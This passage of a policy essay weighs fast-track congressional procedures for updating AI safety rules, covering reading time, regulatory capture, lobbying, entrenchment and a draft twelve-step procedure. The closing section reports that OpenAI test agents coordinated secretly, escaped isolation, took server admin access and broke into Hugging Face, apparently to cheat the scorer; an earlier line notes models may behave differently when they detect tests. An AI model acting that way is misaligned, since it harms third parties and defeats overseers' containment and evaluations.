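| Scheduled review | 0 | Staff time, and possibly a correction |

Together they add 35 days. At the February 2026 pace, models' task length would grow by nearly a fifth in that time.

**The evidence file** should contain the test results, the cost estimates, the commission's answers to the main objections and any dissent among its members. It should justify each item separately, as the Lords committee recommended, so that an unrelated exemption is harder to slip in. Most of this work happens before the commission submits its proposal, and the 21 days give outsiders time to find mistakes. Agencies usually allow at least 30 days, but for much longer documents.

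**Reading time** can shrink to almost nothing without a fixed minimum. In 1972 a court ruled that the army in Northern Ireland had no legal power to arrest people, and Parliament reversed the ruling the same day. The Lord Chancellor, the minister in charge of the courts, had not read the 30-page judgment, which was still arriving by telex. The minimum period should restart after any substantive change, or a proposer could publish a harmless draft and rewrite it on the last day.

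**An alternative text** would weaken the proposer's control of the agenda. In the earlier example, the present rule is at 2 on a scale of strictness, the median legislator wants 5 and the proposer wants 10. With no alternative, the proposer can win a rule at 8. But if opponents can offer one alternative, and members choose between the two texts before voting on whether to adopt the winner, opponents who want weak rules can beat 8 with a text just above 2, because it is slightly closer to what the median legislator wants. The proposer therefore does best to ask for about 5, which no alternative can beat. This works only if the proposer's opponents hold the right to offer the alternative, since an ally would not challenge the 8.

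Both chambers would need to consider the same alternative, one after the other. In 1972, the British government introduced almost identical bills in both Houses to take over the running of Northern Ireland, and the Houses worked in parallel with no room for changes. Sir Joseph Pilling, then a young official, had to write speeches explaining why every proposed amendment was terrible, when the real objection was that any amendment would cause a delay.

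**A sunset clause** doesn't delay a law's passage, but it can cause another rush when the law is about to expire. The Lords committee wanted one in most fast-tracked laws. Britain's 1974 anti-terrorism law was due to lapse after six months, but Parliament kept renewing it. Baker thought the regular debates useful, while the law professor Brice Dickson told the inquiry that members had too little time and evidence to judge how the law was working. Many of the law's provisions are now permanent. In 2005 Parliament replaced expiring detention powers in 17 days, ending with a 36-hour sitting. For AI rules, a sunset clause makes most sense for emergency updates that skipped the evidence file or the reading time. Such an update should expire after the next scheduled vote, so that members can deal with it then.

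**A scheduled review** should come sooner than the one or two years the Lords committee proposed. At the February 2026 pace, task length would grow about 2.4-fold in six months and almost sixfold in a year, so six months is a better interval for tests. Someone other than the proposer should carry out the review, and there should be a way to bring its findings back to a vote. The Hansard Society suggested a committee of both Houses that could send a hurried law back to Parliament. An AI statute could instead let the reviewer reopen the fast track for one corrected proposal if, for example, every frontier model now passes the required test.

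## Keeping regulated companies from controlling the process

Whoever writes or reviews an update to AI safety rules will need help from the companies those rules regulate, because the companies have the models, much of the test data and many of the people who understand them. A company could use that position to shape the rules in its own favour. When regulated interests control a public decision at the public's expense, this is called capture.

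### How to recognise capture

The economist George Stigler made the idea of regulatory capture famous in a 1971 article. Governments can keep out competitors and hand out money, so industries have good reason to seek that power for themselves. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists five weaknesses in it, the first of which is that Stigler claimed too much.

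*Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter, 2014) argues that proving regulatory capture takes evidence of what the public interest required, of a decision that departed from it in the industry's favour, and of industry action that caused the departure. Few studies supply all three. Researchers have mostly found correlations between official decisions and what an industry wanted, but sometimes the industry is right. For example, a complaint from developers that leads a commission to drop a test is useful if every new model passes that test. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) concludes that people often misdiagnose capture and that governments may be able to prevent it.

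Companies can capture the process with money, by funding legislators' campaigns or paying for attacks on them, or with information that officials can't get elsewhere. Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook without any pressure, which James Kwak calls "cultural capture" in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. And companies can influence who becomes an official.

### Choosing the commissioners

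Congressional leaders suggested six of the nine members of the 2005 base closure commission. If they did the same for an AI commission, companies would lobby them over the names. Similarly, Balla and Wright found in 2001 that applicants for the Environmental Protection Agency's advisory committees had a better chance of a seat if groups lobbying Congress had endorsed them.

A commissioner's work history also matters. In 1979 Gormley found that members of the Federal Communications Commission who had worked in a regulated industry were more likely to vote in its favor. Their old jobs may have influenced them, or they may have already agreed with the industry when they chose to work there.

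Lee and You's *Bureaucratic Revolving Doors and Interest Group Participation in Policymaking* traces the careers of officials at the US trade negotiating office from 1997 to 2017. When a company's former employee joined the office, the company spent less on lobbying and took part less in the office's advisory committees. The drop was larger if the new official had a law degree or a high starting salary. Lee and You think the companies needed to lobby less because someone inside already understood what they wanted. The study measured the companies' activity, not the office's decisions, so the companies may have gained nothing. Still, a developer with a former employee on an AI commission might rarely appear in the commission's visitor records, so those records could understate its influence.

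Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would also exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models.

### Seeing the draft before Congress does

The Trade Act of 1974 created the trade fast track and committees of private advisers, who can read US negotiating proposals and suggest changes. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Business Interests Dominate U.S. Trade Advisory System* (2023) counts 479 advisers on 27 committees, of whom 401, or 84%, represented business. In the technology sector, 14 of 16 advisers did. Advisers could read the texts through a website, while members of Congress had to go to a secure room to read them.

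The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Voice of Business* disputes the account given by the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power. It says business and agriculture hold only a small minority of the 14 seats on the most senior committee. The American Prospect counted six corporate representatives there, which is not a small minority. According to the American Economic Liberties Project, business representatives predominated on 25 of the other 26 committees.

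The number of seats companies held doesn't show whether their advisers changed any trade agreement, and companies do have relevant expertise. It is more troubling that they could see the text and ask for changes while most of the public had no access, and that Congress later had to vote on it without amendments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Industry Trade Advisory Center* has invited applications for the industry committees' 2026–2030 term, and one of those committees covers the digital economy. An AI commission can consult companies and still avoid this problem by publishing its draft criteria to everyone on the same day.

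### Did politics decide which bases closed?

Base closures offer an unusually good test of whether a commission reduces political influence. The political scientist Douglas Arnold studied Army and Air Force decisions from 1952 to 1974, before the commissions existed, and found that members of Congress on the military committees protected their bases better than other members did. *The impact of political factors on military base closures* (Beaulier, Hall and Lynch, 2011) found no evidence of political influence in the 2005 round. That is encouraging, but a single round includes few major closures, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

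The evidence from the 1990s is less reassuring. Schwalbe's *A Statistical Analysis of the House of Representatives Vote on Base Closures* cites Whicker and Giannatasio's study of the 1991 and 1993 rounds. The only statistically significant variable describing a state's congressional delegation was its number of members on the Armed Services, Appropriations and Budget committees. Schwalbe doesn't say whether states with more members on these committees lost more bases or fewer.

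Schwalbe, an Air Force colonel, then analysed how representatives voted on three of the lists.

| House vote | Support for the list among members with a major base on it | Support among other members |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 62.5% | 90.9% |
| 1991 | 58.3% | 87.5% |
| 1995 | 61.9% | 83.1% |

Members with a base at risk were much less likely to support the list, but most still did. These figures cover only the votes, so they can't show whether politics influenced the choice of bases.

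In 1991 Representative Patricia Schroeder, a Democrat, complained that 19 of the 21 major bases due to close were in Democratic districts. Schwalbe counts 17 Democratic districts and seven Republican ones in that round. Democrats held about 61% of House seats, so an even-handed list of 24 districts would have included about 15 of theirs. Chance could easily produce a split of 17 to seven, but 19 out of 21 would be less likely.

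According to Schwalbe, before the commissions saw anything, the heads of the armed services had arranged which service would lose the most bases in each round: the Air Force in 1991, the Navy in 1993 and the Army in 1995. A commission that checked each base against the criteria could easily miss such a deal. The SANDBOX Act would give AI companies similar early influence, because their waiver requests would help determine which rules the White House proposed to repeal.

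A 2005 case illustrates Carpenter's warning about proof. John Thune had won his Senate seat after telling voters that his White House ties would help protect Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota. The Pentagon put Ellsworth on its closure list anyway, the Los Angeles Times (2005) reported. The commission later voted to keep it open. Thune may have influenced the commission, or the commissioners may have thought the Pentagon was wrong about the base.

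### Results that only the companies have

Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Suppose a developer's unreleased model already takes over every test network that a commission is considering. The developer knows that each of these tests will soon apply to its products, but the commission doesn't know this. The developer could recommend whichever test would burden it least and support the recommendation with accurate data about its released models.

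Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries. A model will usually do worse if the tester gives it little computing time or leaves its safeguards on. The AI Security Institute switched off the safeguards for its Zero Energy tests, which an outside tester generally can't do without the developer's help. A commission should therefore ask how a company ran each test and whether it ran others that it didn't report.

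Companies and their trade groups also supply economic evidence. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by roughly $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. A commission without economists would struggle to produce a better estimate.

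### Election spending and lobbying in 2026

Two networks of super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums, fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

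More than a quarter of that went to one Democratic primary in New York. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety.

The spending won few close races in November. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the combined spending of cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million and finds that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Meta had already taken back $25 million of its $65 million midterm fund (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*).

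The networks can lose elections without losing influence, though. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future's autumn money went mostly to safe seats. Spending can't change who wins a safe seat, but it may earn the goodwill of a legislator who is sure to vote on AI laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes another aim, which is to punish legislators who push state AI rules. This might deter other legislators even if someone with similar views replaces the candidate the industry attacks.

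Researchers disagree about how companies' lobbying and donations affect technical decisions. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* examines companies' requests for exemptions from the tariffs that the United States imposed from 2018. Companies that had donated to the president's party were more likely to get an exemption, and those that had donated to the opposition were less likely. That looks more like reward and punishment than persuasion. But Yan (2025), in *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process*, fitted a model to 50,000 requests and concluded that lobbying gave the government useful information and moderated the tariffs. Both could be right, since a donor's request can contain accurate information about its supply chain. A commission should keep accepting companies' evidence but have no role in their donations.

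Companies also lobby the people who draft the bills. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that an industry-funded trip took a dozen congressional aides to Austin in 2026 to meet Google, Nvidia and other companies seeking preemption. So far the companies haven't obtained the law they want. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one.

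### Whether a short public vote is harder to capture

Companies have the money to follow a rule through years of drafts and meetings, while most voters and small organisations don't. A fast-track vote happens on a known date and puts every member on record. Supporters can therefore argue that fast track is harder for companies to control than rulemaking that gets little public attention.

The best evidence for this is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Public hostility to the industry then became an election issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran ads on holding technology companies accountable. Tech Oversight isn't a neutral source, because it is urging Democrats to continue this campaign, but local ballot measures also suggest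 public hostility, since voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41.

However, the Senate defeated the moratorium with an amendment, and a fast track would ban amendments. If a commission had packaged the moratorium with a popular new safety test, senators would have had to accept or reject both. The industry also kept trying after its defeat. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

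Visibility also helps less when few voters understand the issue. People notice a data centre or a higher electricity bill, but they're unlikely to compare two cyber ranges. In 2025 Congress voted publicly to cancel the rule on overdraft fees at very large banks, as the banks wanted. The earlier stages of a fast track get less attention than the vote, and fewer people control them. Companies might need to persuade only five members of a nine-member commission.

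A public vote probably protects best against large, easily understood concessions, such as ending a testing requirement or overriding state laws. It protects much less when the choice is between two thresholds, so protection there has to come from the people and evidence behind the proposal.

### Incumbents, security agencies and advocates

Some companies want stricter rules because they can bear the cost more easily than their rivals. The economist Sam Peltzman gives examples in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford it more easily than small innovators. The bank safety rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. Peltzman still thinks such rules can do more good than harm.

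Anthropic's support for AI safeguards could be sincere and still hurt smaller competitors. A commission can check for this harm by estimating what each test would cost the smallest company it covers. If the cost is high, exempting that company may be better than weakening the test for everyone.

Security agencies have interests of their own. The Commerce Department issued November's chip rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting. An agency that uses AI for hacking might want to weaken a restriction on hacking ability or keep the evidence secret. If a commission relies on classified results, at least some commissioners need clearance to examine them, and the commission should state in its published proposal which conclusions depend on those results.

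Advocacy groups may want a test because it slows AI development, even if it doesn't measure danger well. They may also depend on AI companies for money. According to Sledge, Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it goes to elections. Any group that submits evidence should disclose its large donors, as a company would disclose its stake in the result.

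### Remedies, and the evidence for them

An AI commission needs in-house staff who can test models independently and change a test without warning the developer. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by measuring exhaust on the road. A power to demand Volkswagen's test records would have been of limited use, because the results were misleading. In-house staff might still miss some deception, since a model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

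Government testers would need a legal right to test unreleased models and to see results that companies chose not to publish. Without that right, a developer could withdraw access from a tester who reported problems. The government would also have to pay testers enough to stop companies from hiring them away, which would probably cost more than any of the other remedies.

Conflict-of-interest rules have a mixed record, and most of the evidence comes from the Food and Drug Administration's expert committees. Lurie and colleagues found in 2006 that excluding members with financial conflicts would have made the votes less favourable to drugs in most meetings, but wouldn't have changed any majority decision. Pham-Kanter found in 2014 that members with ties only to the drug's maker were more likely to vote for the drug, while members with ties to several companies showed no such bias. An AI commission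 should therefore bar people who hold shares in a single developer or expect to return to work there, and be less concerned about people who have advised several competing developers.

Contact logs cost little and can expose a company that visits every week. But Lee and You's findings imply that a log of meetings will miss the company with the best connections, so the log should also list commissioners' past employers. Open meetings help too. *Base Closure and Realignment (1992)* records that the 1991 commission held 15 hearings in Washington, 14 more around the country and several televised deliberations. According to Hiebert, by 2005 at least two commissioners also had to visit a base before the commission could add it to the list. Nobody has measured how much these practices contributed to the lack of detectable political influence in 2005.

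Staggered terms would stop one president from filling every seat at once, but they offer weaker protection since the Supreme Court's decision of June 2026, which may allow a president to dismiss commissioners before their terms end. Congress could avoid that by placing the commission in the legislative branch and limiting it to proposing changes, which Congress would then enact. Congressional leaders would control the appointments, so companies would have fewer people to lobby. Giving each party's leaders half the seats would make it harder for a company to win a majority through one party, but it would also cause more deadlocks.

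## Making the procedure hold when a majority wants out

Rules about commissioners and evidence matter only if the promised vote takes place. Either chamber of Congress can call off a fast-track vote without the other's consent, and the House has done it within two days of receiving a bill.

### Binding oneself and binding others

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. If an army burns the bridge behind it, its enemy has to expect a fight because the army cannot retreat. The political theorist Jon Elster was more interested in people who fear their own later weakness. His example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens sing. For Elster, binding oneself means making a later decision more likely by setting up a causal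 process in the outside world, as Ulysses did with the rope, so a private resolution to resist would not count.

The trade fast track resembles Schelling's case, because Congress binds itself to reassure foreign governments, while the base closures are closer to Elster's. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, describe members who agreed that bases should close but expected to give in to their own voters when the time came. An AI procedure would guard mainly against neglect, since few members are tempted to set a bad compute threshold but many would be happy never to vote on one.

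Elster later revised the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), which argues that a society is not one person with a weak will, and that people who write constitutions mostly bind others, including their rivals and later generations. Similarly, if Congress passed an AI safety statute in 2027, it would be committing members elected in 2028 and 2030 to hold votes, but those members would have a way to undo the commitment.

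### How one chamber gets out

Article I, section 5 of the Constitution lets each house "determine the Rules of its Proceedings". A fast-track clause in a statute therefore has the same force as any other House or Senate rule, and the Congressional Research Service explains that either house can amend, waive or ignore it. Congress usually says so in the statute. The Congressional Review Act and the Trade Act both recognise "the constitutional right of either House to change the rules" at any time.

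Courts are unlikely to enforce the procedure. The Heritage Foundation points out that a legislator who loses a vote has generally suffered no injury that a court will recognise, and that judges tend to leave disputes over congressional rules to Congress. In 1982 a federal appeals court refused to consider whether Congress had broken the special procedures in a law on Alaskan natural gas.

A majority can set aside a fast-track procedure most easily in the House. The Rules Committee, which the majority's leaders control, writes a resolution to do so, and the House can pass it by a simple majority after an hour's debate. Each new House also adopts its rules again, including those in statutes, and can leave the procedure out.

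In the Senate, setting a timetable aside normally takes unanimous consent, so a single objection can block it. But a simple majority can vote against taking up the measure or set a new precedent, as it did in 2025 over California's vehicle waivers. *Trade Agreement Implementation* (Beth, 2001) describes two less visible ways to avoid the timetable in either chamber. The presiding officer can rule that a bill doesn't qualify for the fast track, or the chamber can take up a different bill under its ordinary rules.

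### Five times the House changed the terms

| Vote the House had promised | What the House did | What happened, or would have happened, without a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the 1988 base closures | Postponed it in March 1989 | The bases would close |
| Rejecting the 2005 base closures | Let only the majority leader or a designee call it | The bases would close |
| Approving the Colombia trade agreement | Removed the deadlines in April 2008 | The agreement waited until 2011 |
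| Medicare savings | Switched the procedure off in 2008 and 2009 | Congress enacted no savings plan |
| Ending the emergencies behind President Trump's tariffs | Stopped counting days in 2025 | The tariffs continued |

The 1989 change was mostly for convenience. The statute would have let any member call up the resolution in March, but Representative Les Aspin obtained unanimous consent to wait until 18 April. The House later replaced that arrangement too, and rejected the resolution on 18 April.

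The change on 29 September 2005 was more serious. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law let any member call up the resolution of disapproval, but the House limited that right to the majority leader or someone the leader chose. That restored the leadership's power to prevent a vote, which the fast track was designed to remove. The House still voted, and the closures survived easily.

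In April 2008 the House majority used its power to block a vote on the Colombia trade agreement, which President Bush had sent to Congress over the objections of its leaders. The U.S. House of Representatives' one-sentence *H. Res. 1092* (2008) cancelled the committee deadline, the deadline for a final vote and the privileged motion to take up the bill, but kept the ban on amendments. It passed on 10 April by 224 votes to 195.

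The Congressional Record's *Relating to the Consideration of H.R. 5724* (2008) shows how each side understood the promise. Representative Louise Slaughter, a Democrat, said the House was only taking back its right to choose a date. Charles Rangel, who chaired the trade committee, argued that the president had broken with custom first, by not consulting members properly. David Dreier, a Republican, replied that officials had met with Congress 160 times before and during the negotiations, and that allies would now conclude "our word at the negotiating table cannot be trusted".

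Dreier's prediction is hard to test, but the damage can't have been complete, since other countries later signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership. The delay may even have improved the deal. Democrats had objected to the murders of Colombian trade unionists, and in April 2011 Colombia agreed to a plan to protect workers' rights. Congress approved the agreement six months later, but the fast-track vote had taken three and a half years.

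### The Medicare trigger

A 2003 law tried to make Congress confront the cost of Medicare. If Medicare's trustees forecast two years in a row that general tax revenue will soon cover more than 45% of the program's spending, they issue a warning. The president must then propose a remedy, and Congress must consider legislation on a fast track.

President Bush sent Congress a proposal in February 2008. In July the House voted 231 to 184 to suspend its part of the procedure for the rest of that Congress. The next House did the same in January 2009 with one line in its opening rules package, as KFF Health News' *House Eliminates Medicare ‘Trigger’ in Rules Package* reported.

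Later Houses didn't need to suspend the procedure, because presidents stopped sending proposals. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022) counts one proposal and no resulting laws up to that year. The trustees kept issuing warnings, and the 2026 warning was the ninth in a row, according to AARP. The procedure is still in the House rules manual.

This is the worst precedent for an AI procedure, because lawmakers neglected the problem despite a procedure designed to prevent that. They could do so partly because ignoring the warning had no consequences. The law gave ordinary House members a way to force a bill out of committee, but only if the Budget Committee chairman certified that the bill would solve the funding problem. A majority that didn't want a vote could therefore rely on its own chairman to withhold certification.

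The president's role was another weakness. Under the Constitution, the president is to recommend such measures "as he shall judge necessary and expedient", and the Bush and Obama administrations both took this to mean that Congress cannot demand a proposal. The Congressional Research Service doubts this reading applies when the president can choose the proposal's contents, but no court has settled the matter. An AI statute that relied on the Commerce Department for proposals could meet the same objection, which a commission in the legislative branch would avoid.

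### Days that did not count

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 gives a committee 15 calendar days to release a resolution ending an emergency, and the full chamber three more to vote. In February 2025, President Trump declared an emergency to justify tariffs on imports from Canada, Mexico and China. The following month, House Republicans added a clause to a resolution setting the terms of debate on a government funding bill. Under that clause, no remaining day of the year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions to end the emergency.

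The deadline stayed in the statute but could never arrive. In April the House adopted a similar clause for Trump's worldwide tariffs. The Senate voted that month to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs, but House leaders did not have to schedule a vote. The arrangement lasted until February 2026, when a few Republicans joined Democrats to defeat another extension. The House then also voted to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs.

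That outcome is mildly encouraging, because leaders need a majority to suspend a vote and may not get one. But members usually follow their leaders on procedural questions. They could also tell voters they had supported a bill to keep the government open, rather than a measure to protect tariffs. Opponents of the Colombia trade deal at least had to debate their suspension openly.

In these cases, what happened without a vote determined who gained when the House avoided one. The president's trade agreement stalled because it needed approval, while the president's tariffs continued because ending them required a new measure. In an AI procedure, suspending the vote would keep the old thresholds and tests if updates needed Congress's approval, but it would protect the agency's new rule if updates took effect unless Congress disapproved them.

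### Whether a later majority should be free to leave

Legal scholars call it entrenchment when one legislature binds the next. Posner and Vermeule give the example of a law that bans bicycles in a park and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal either the ban or the voting requirement itself. Most scholars think Congress cannot do this. Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, names 14 scholars who hold that entrenchment is unwise, uncommon and unconstitutional.

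Posner and Vermeule disagree, arguing that nothing in the Constitution forbids entrenchment and that it can be useful. For example, a government that cannot easily repudiate its debts pays less to borrow. They also argue that every law burdens later legislatures to some extent. Even a sunset clause burdens a future majority, which has to act if it wants to keep the law.

Their critics think an easy exit is good for democracy. Julian Eule objected that entrenchment takes decisions away from the people who know most about society's current needs. Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, feared that a temporary radical majority could impose its views long after losing power, as Doran recounts. This argument is especially strong for AI, because the Congress of 2030 will know things that the Congress of 2027 can only guess, such as which tests worked and which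 dangers appeared.

*Using Statutes To Set Legislative Rules* (Bruhl, 2003) addresses a further difficulty with procedural rules. If a statutory timetable really bound the House, the House could not change its own schedule without the agreement of the Senate and the president. Posner and Vermeule accept that this may be a sound reason to let each house opt out, even though they reject the general case against entrenchment.

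Doran thinks the dispute over absolute bans on repeal is largely pointless, because a later Congress decides for itself whether its laws are valid. In practice, entrenchment is "soft," meaning that it makes a change harder without preventing it. How much harder depends on how far later members choose to respect the arrangement. By that standard, a fast-track clause is a weak precommitment.

The democratic argument for letting a majority opt out easily is also weaker when it is opting out of a vote rather than a policy. A majority that dislikes a proposed AI test can vote it down, so suspending the vote mainly lets it avoid going on record. Members have a better reason for delay when they want to negotiate changes, as they did over the Colombia trade agreement, or when new evidence has made the proposal outdated. A statute could allow one postponement of fixed length for these cases.

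### Why some procedures lasted

All three later Congresses bound by the 1990 base closure law followed it. The third had Republican majorities in both chambers after decades of Democratic control of the House, but the House still upheld the 1995 closure list by a wide margin. By contrast, the Budget Control Act of 2011 capped spending for ten years, and Doran shows that three later laws relaxed the caps for six of those years.

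Automatic cuts enforced the spending caps in both laws, which gave both a strong default. A default therefore protects a policy from one reluctant chamber, but not from a broad agreement to abandon it. The caps limited spending on programmes that each party valued, so both parties had reason to trade the caps away. The base closures, by contrast, hurt few members and had the Pentagon's support.

That support probably mattered as much as the legal design. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines William Eskridge and John Ferejohn's similar argument that social movements and implementing agencies help entrench some statutes. An AI procedure might win support from testing firms, insurers, and developers that already meet the standard, though these groups might also defend an obsolete test.

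Limiting how long the procedure lasts also helps. The 1990 law provided for only three rounds in five years, so members knew when their obligation would end. Trade law combines a permanent procedure with temporary permission to use it. Beth notes that Congress has usually changed the conditions when renewing that permission, which gives a new majority something to bargain over besides abolition. But the permission often lapses. An AI statute could limit the fast track to a few scheduled votes, as long as the existing thresholds and tests stayed in force afterwards.

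The remaining protection is to make suspension embarrassing. Posner and Vermeule discuss laws that Congress can override only by naming them, and think the publicity discourages quiet favours to interest groups. The National Emergencies Act contains such a clause. That clause didn't prevent the 2025 manoeuvre, which named the act, but in a resolution about other business. Requiring a separate vote on any suspension would help only a little, because the House could waive that requirement too.

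Giving duties to people outside the chamber is more reliable, because the House cannot cancel those duties by changing its own rules. The statute could require an AI commission to publish its proposal and the latest test results on a fixed date, whether or not Congress planned to vote, and require GAO to report every missed vote. These duties come closer to the binding precommitment Elster describes, although Congress could still repeal them by statute or cut the commission's funding.

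### China, an incident and a new government

**A race with China** would probably bring demands to stop adding tests that slow American developers down. If updates needed approval, a House majority could block a stricter test by suspending the vote. But to free developers from existing tests, members would have to pass a law and take public responsibility for removing a safeguard.

A serious incident would create pressure to go faster than the procedure allows. Minimum reading time and the right to offer an alternative text are also chamber rules, so the House could waive them by the same simple majority that can cancel a vote. In the Senate, one member could normally object to a waiver. A built-in emergency route, with a shorter timetable and an early expiry date, would give members less reason to discard the safeguards altogether.

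**A change of government** is the most predictable threat, because the new House will adopt its rules in its first days. It could drop the AI procedure with one line, as the House did with the Medicare trigger. But a new majority that wanted weaker AI safety rules might prefer to keep the fast track, because it prevents a filibuster. If that majority could also influence the commission or agency that writes the proposals, it could use the procedure to undo its predecessors' work.

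## A draft procedure for AI safety rules, tested on three cases

A drafter can limit what a fast track allows a determined majority to do, but can't stop that majority from abusing it. The illustrative procedure below assumes Congress has already passed an AI safety statute with initial thresholds and tests. The day counts are judgment calls, and a drafter with different priorities could reasonably change most of them.

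### The procedure

1. The base statute contains the duties to test models, contain them during tests, keep them secure, report serious incidents and not deceive regulators. Only regular order can change those duties. The fast track covers compute and revenue thresholds, the required tests, and the technical conditions for running tests safely. A wider fast track could respond to more kinds of danger, but a majority could also use it to repeal the whole law.

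2. A nine-member commission in the legislative branch writes every proposal. The Speaker and the three other party leaders in Congress choose two members each, and six of those eight must agree on the ninth. Terms are staggered and last six years. Five votes send a proposal to Congress, so neither party's appointees can do it alone. If no text gets five votes in time, the commission's permanent staff send their own draft. The Commerce Department could do the job with less delay at the start, but it would probably propose what the president wanted.

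3. The commission publishes a draft every 1 February. It also has 30 days to publish one if every frontier model passes a required test, if a serious incident exposes a gap in the rules, or if a threshold turns out to cover many models without dangerous abilities. GAO decides whether one of these events has happened. Letting the commission choose its own moment would be more flexible, but it would add to the power that comes from writing the proposal.

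4. An evidence file accompanies the draft, and anyone can respond for 21 days. The commission then has seven days to answer the main objections, add the newest test results and send Congress a final text. The 30 to 60 days that agencies usually allow for comments would catch more mistakes, but the test results would be older by the time of the vote.

5. Members have 14 days to read the final text. During the first seven, commissioners who opposed it can offer one alternative, which discourages the majority from asking for too much. The first chamber to vote chooses between the two texts, and the second votes yes or no on the winner. The chambers take turns to go first. Open amendments would give members more control, but the House and Senate might never agree on a single version.

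6. Every update needs a resolution of approval, whether it tightens or relaxes the rules, and the present rule stays if Congress does nothing. An approved update is a statute, so most of the lawsuits that delay agency rules don't apply, and neither does the Congressional Review Act. Updates would arrive sooner if they took effect unless Congress objected, but 34 senators could then protect a president's relaxation.

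7. Some relaxations take longer because mistakes may be irreversible. They are dropping a test or a containment condition, exempting a class of models, and more than quadrupling a compute threshold. Members have 90 days to read these proposals instead of 14, and they vote on each change separately. Requiring 60 Senate votes would give stronger protection, but it would also protect obsolete rules.

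8. Each chamber has seven calendar days to vote, by simple majority, after at most two hours of debate in the House and ten in the Senate. A chamber that hasn't voted by the last day must vote then, or within two days of returning from a recess. The Trade Act counts only days in session, which is easier on members but makes the final date unpredictable. An update binds developers 30 days after it becomes law unless it names another date.

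9. Any senator can object to a provision outside the procedure's scope, and waiving the objection takes 60 votes. Senate budget bills already work this way. If a simple majority could waive the objection, it could add almost anything to an update.

10. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce can pause a named AI system for up to 45 days, after which the order lapses unless Congress confirms it. An order with no end date would spare Congress a hurried vote but leave the decision to the official who issued it.

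11. The fast track expires after six years, so members know how long they are committing themselves. The thresholds and tests remain in force. If they expired too, a deadlocked Congress would leave developers with no specific requirements.

12. Six months after each update, GAO reports on whether it is working and can reopen the fast track for one corrected text. The commission can also send one correction within 30 days if Congress rejects its proposal. An annual review would cost less but could leave an obsolete test in place for twice as long.

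An update outside the annual schedule takes up to 128 days from trigger to binding rule. At the February 2026 pace, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would nearly double in that time, so the commission has to add new test results just before Congress starts reading.

### Tightening after the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. It ran thousands of copies of the models as agents that could act on their own, and gave them tasks from a test called ExploitGym. Each task required an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access.

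About 1,200 of the agents found one another on an improvised message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could cheat it.

METR's investigation and a technical report by OpenAI give these dates.

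| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training leave one another messages on an internal server and reach the internet | One OpenAI team noticed some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server, and a monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff, who advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | The server fails, and OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing | Security staff, though the leaders responsible did not grasp what the message board meant |
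| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new board, reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in |
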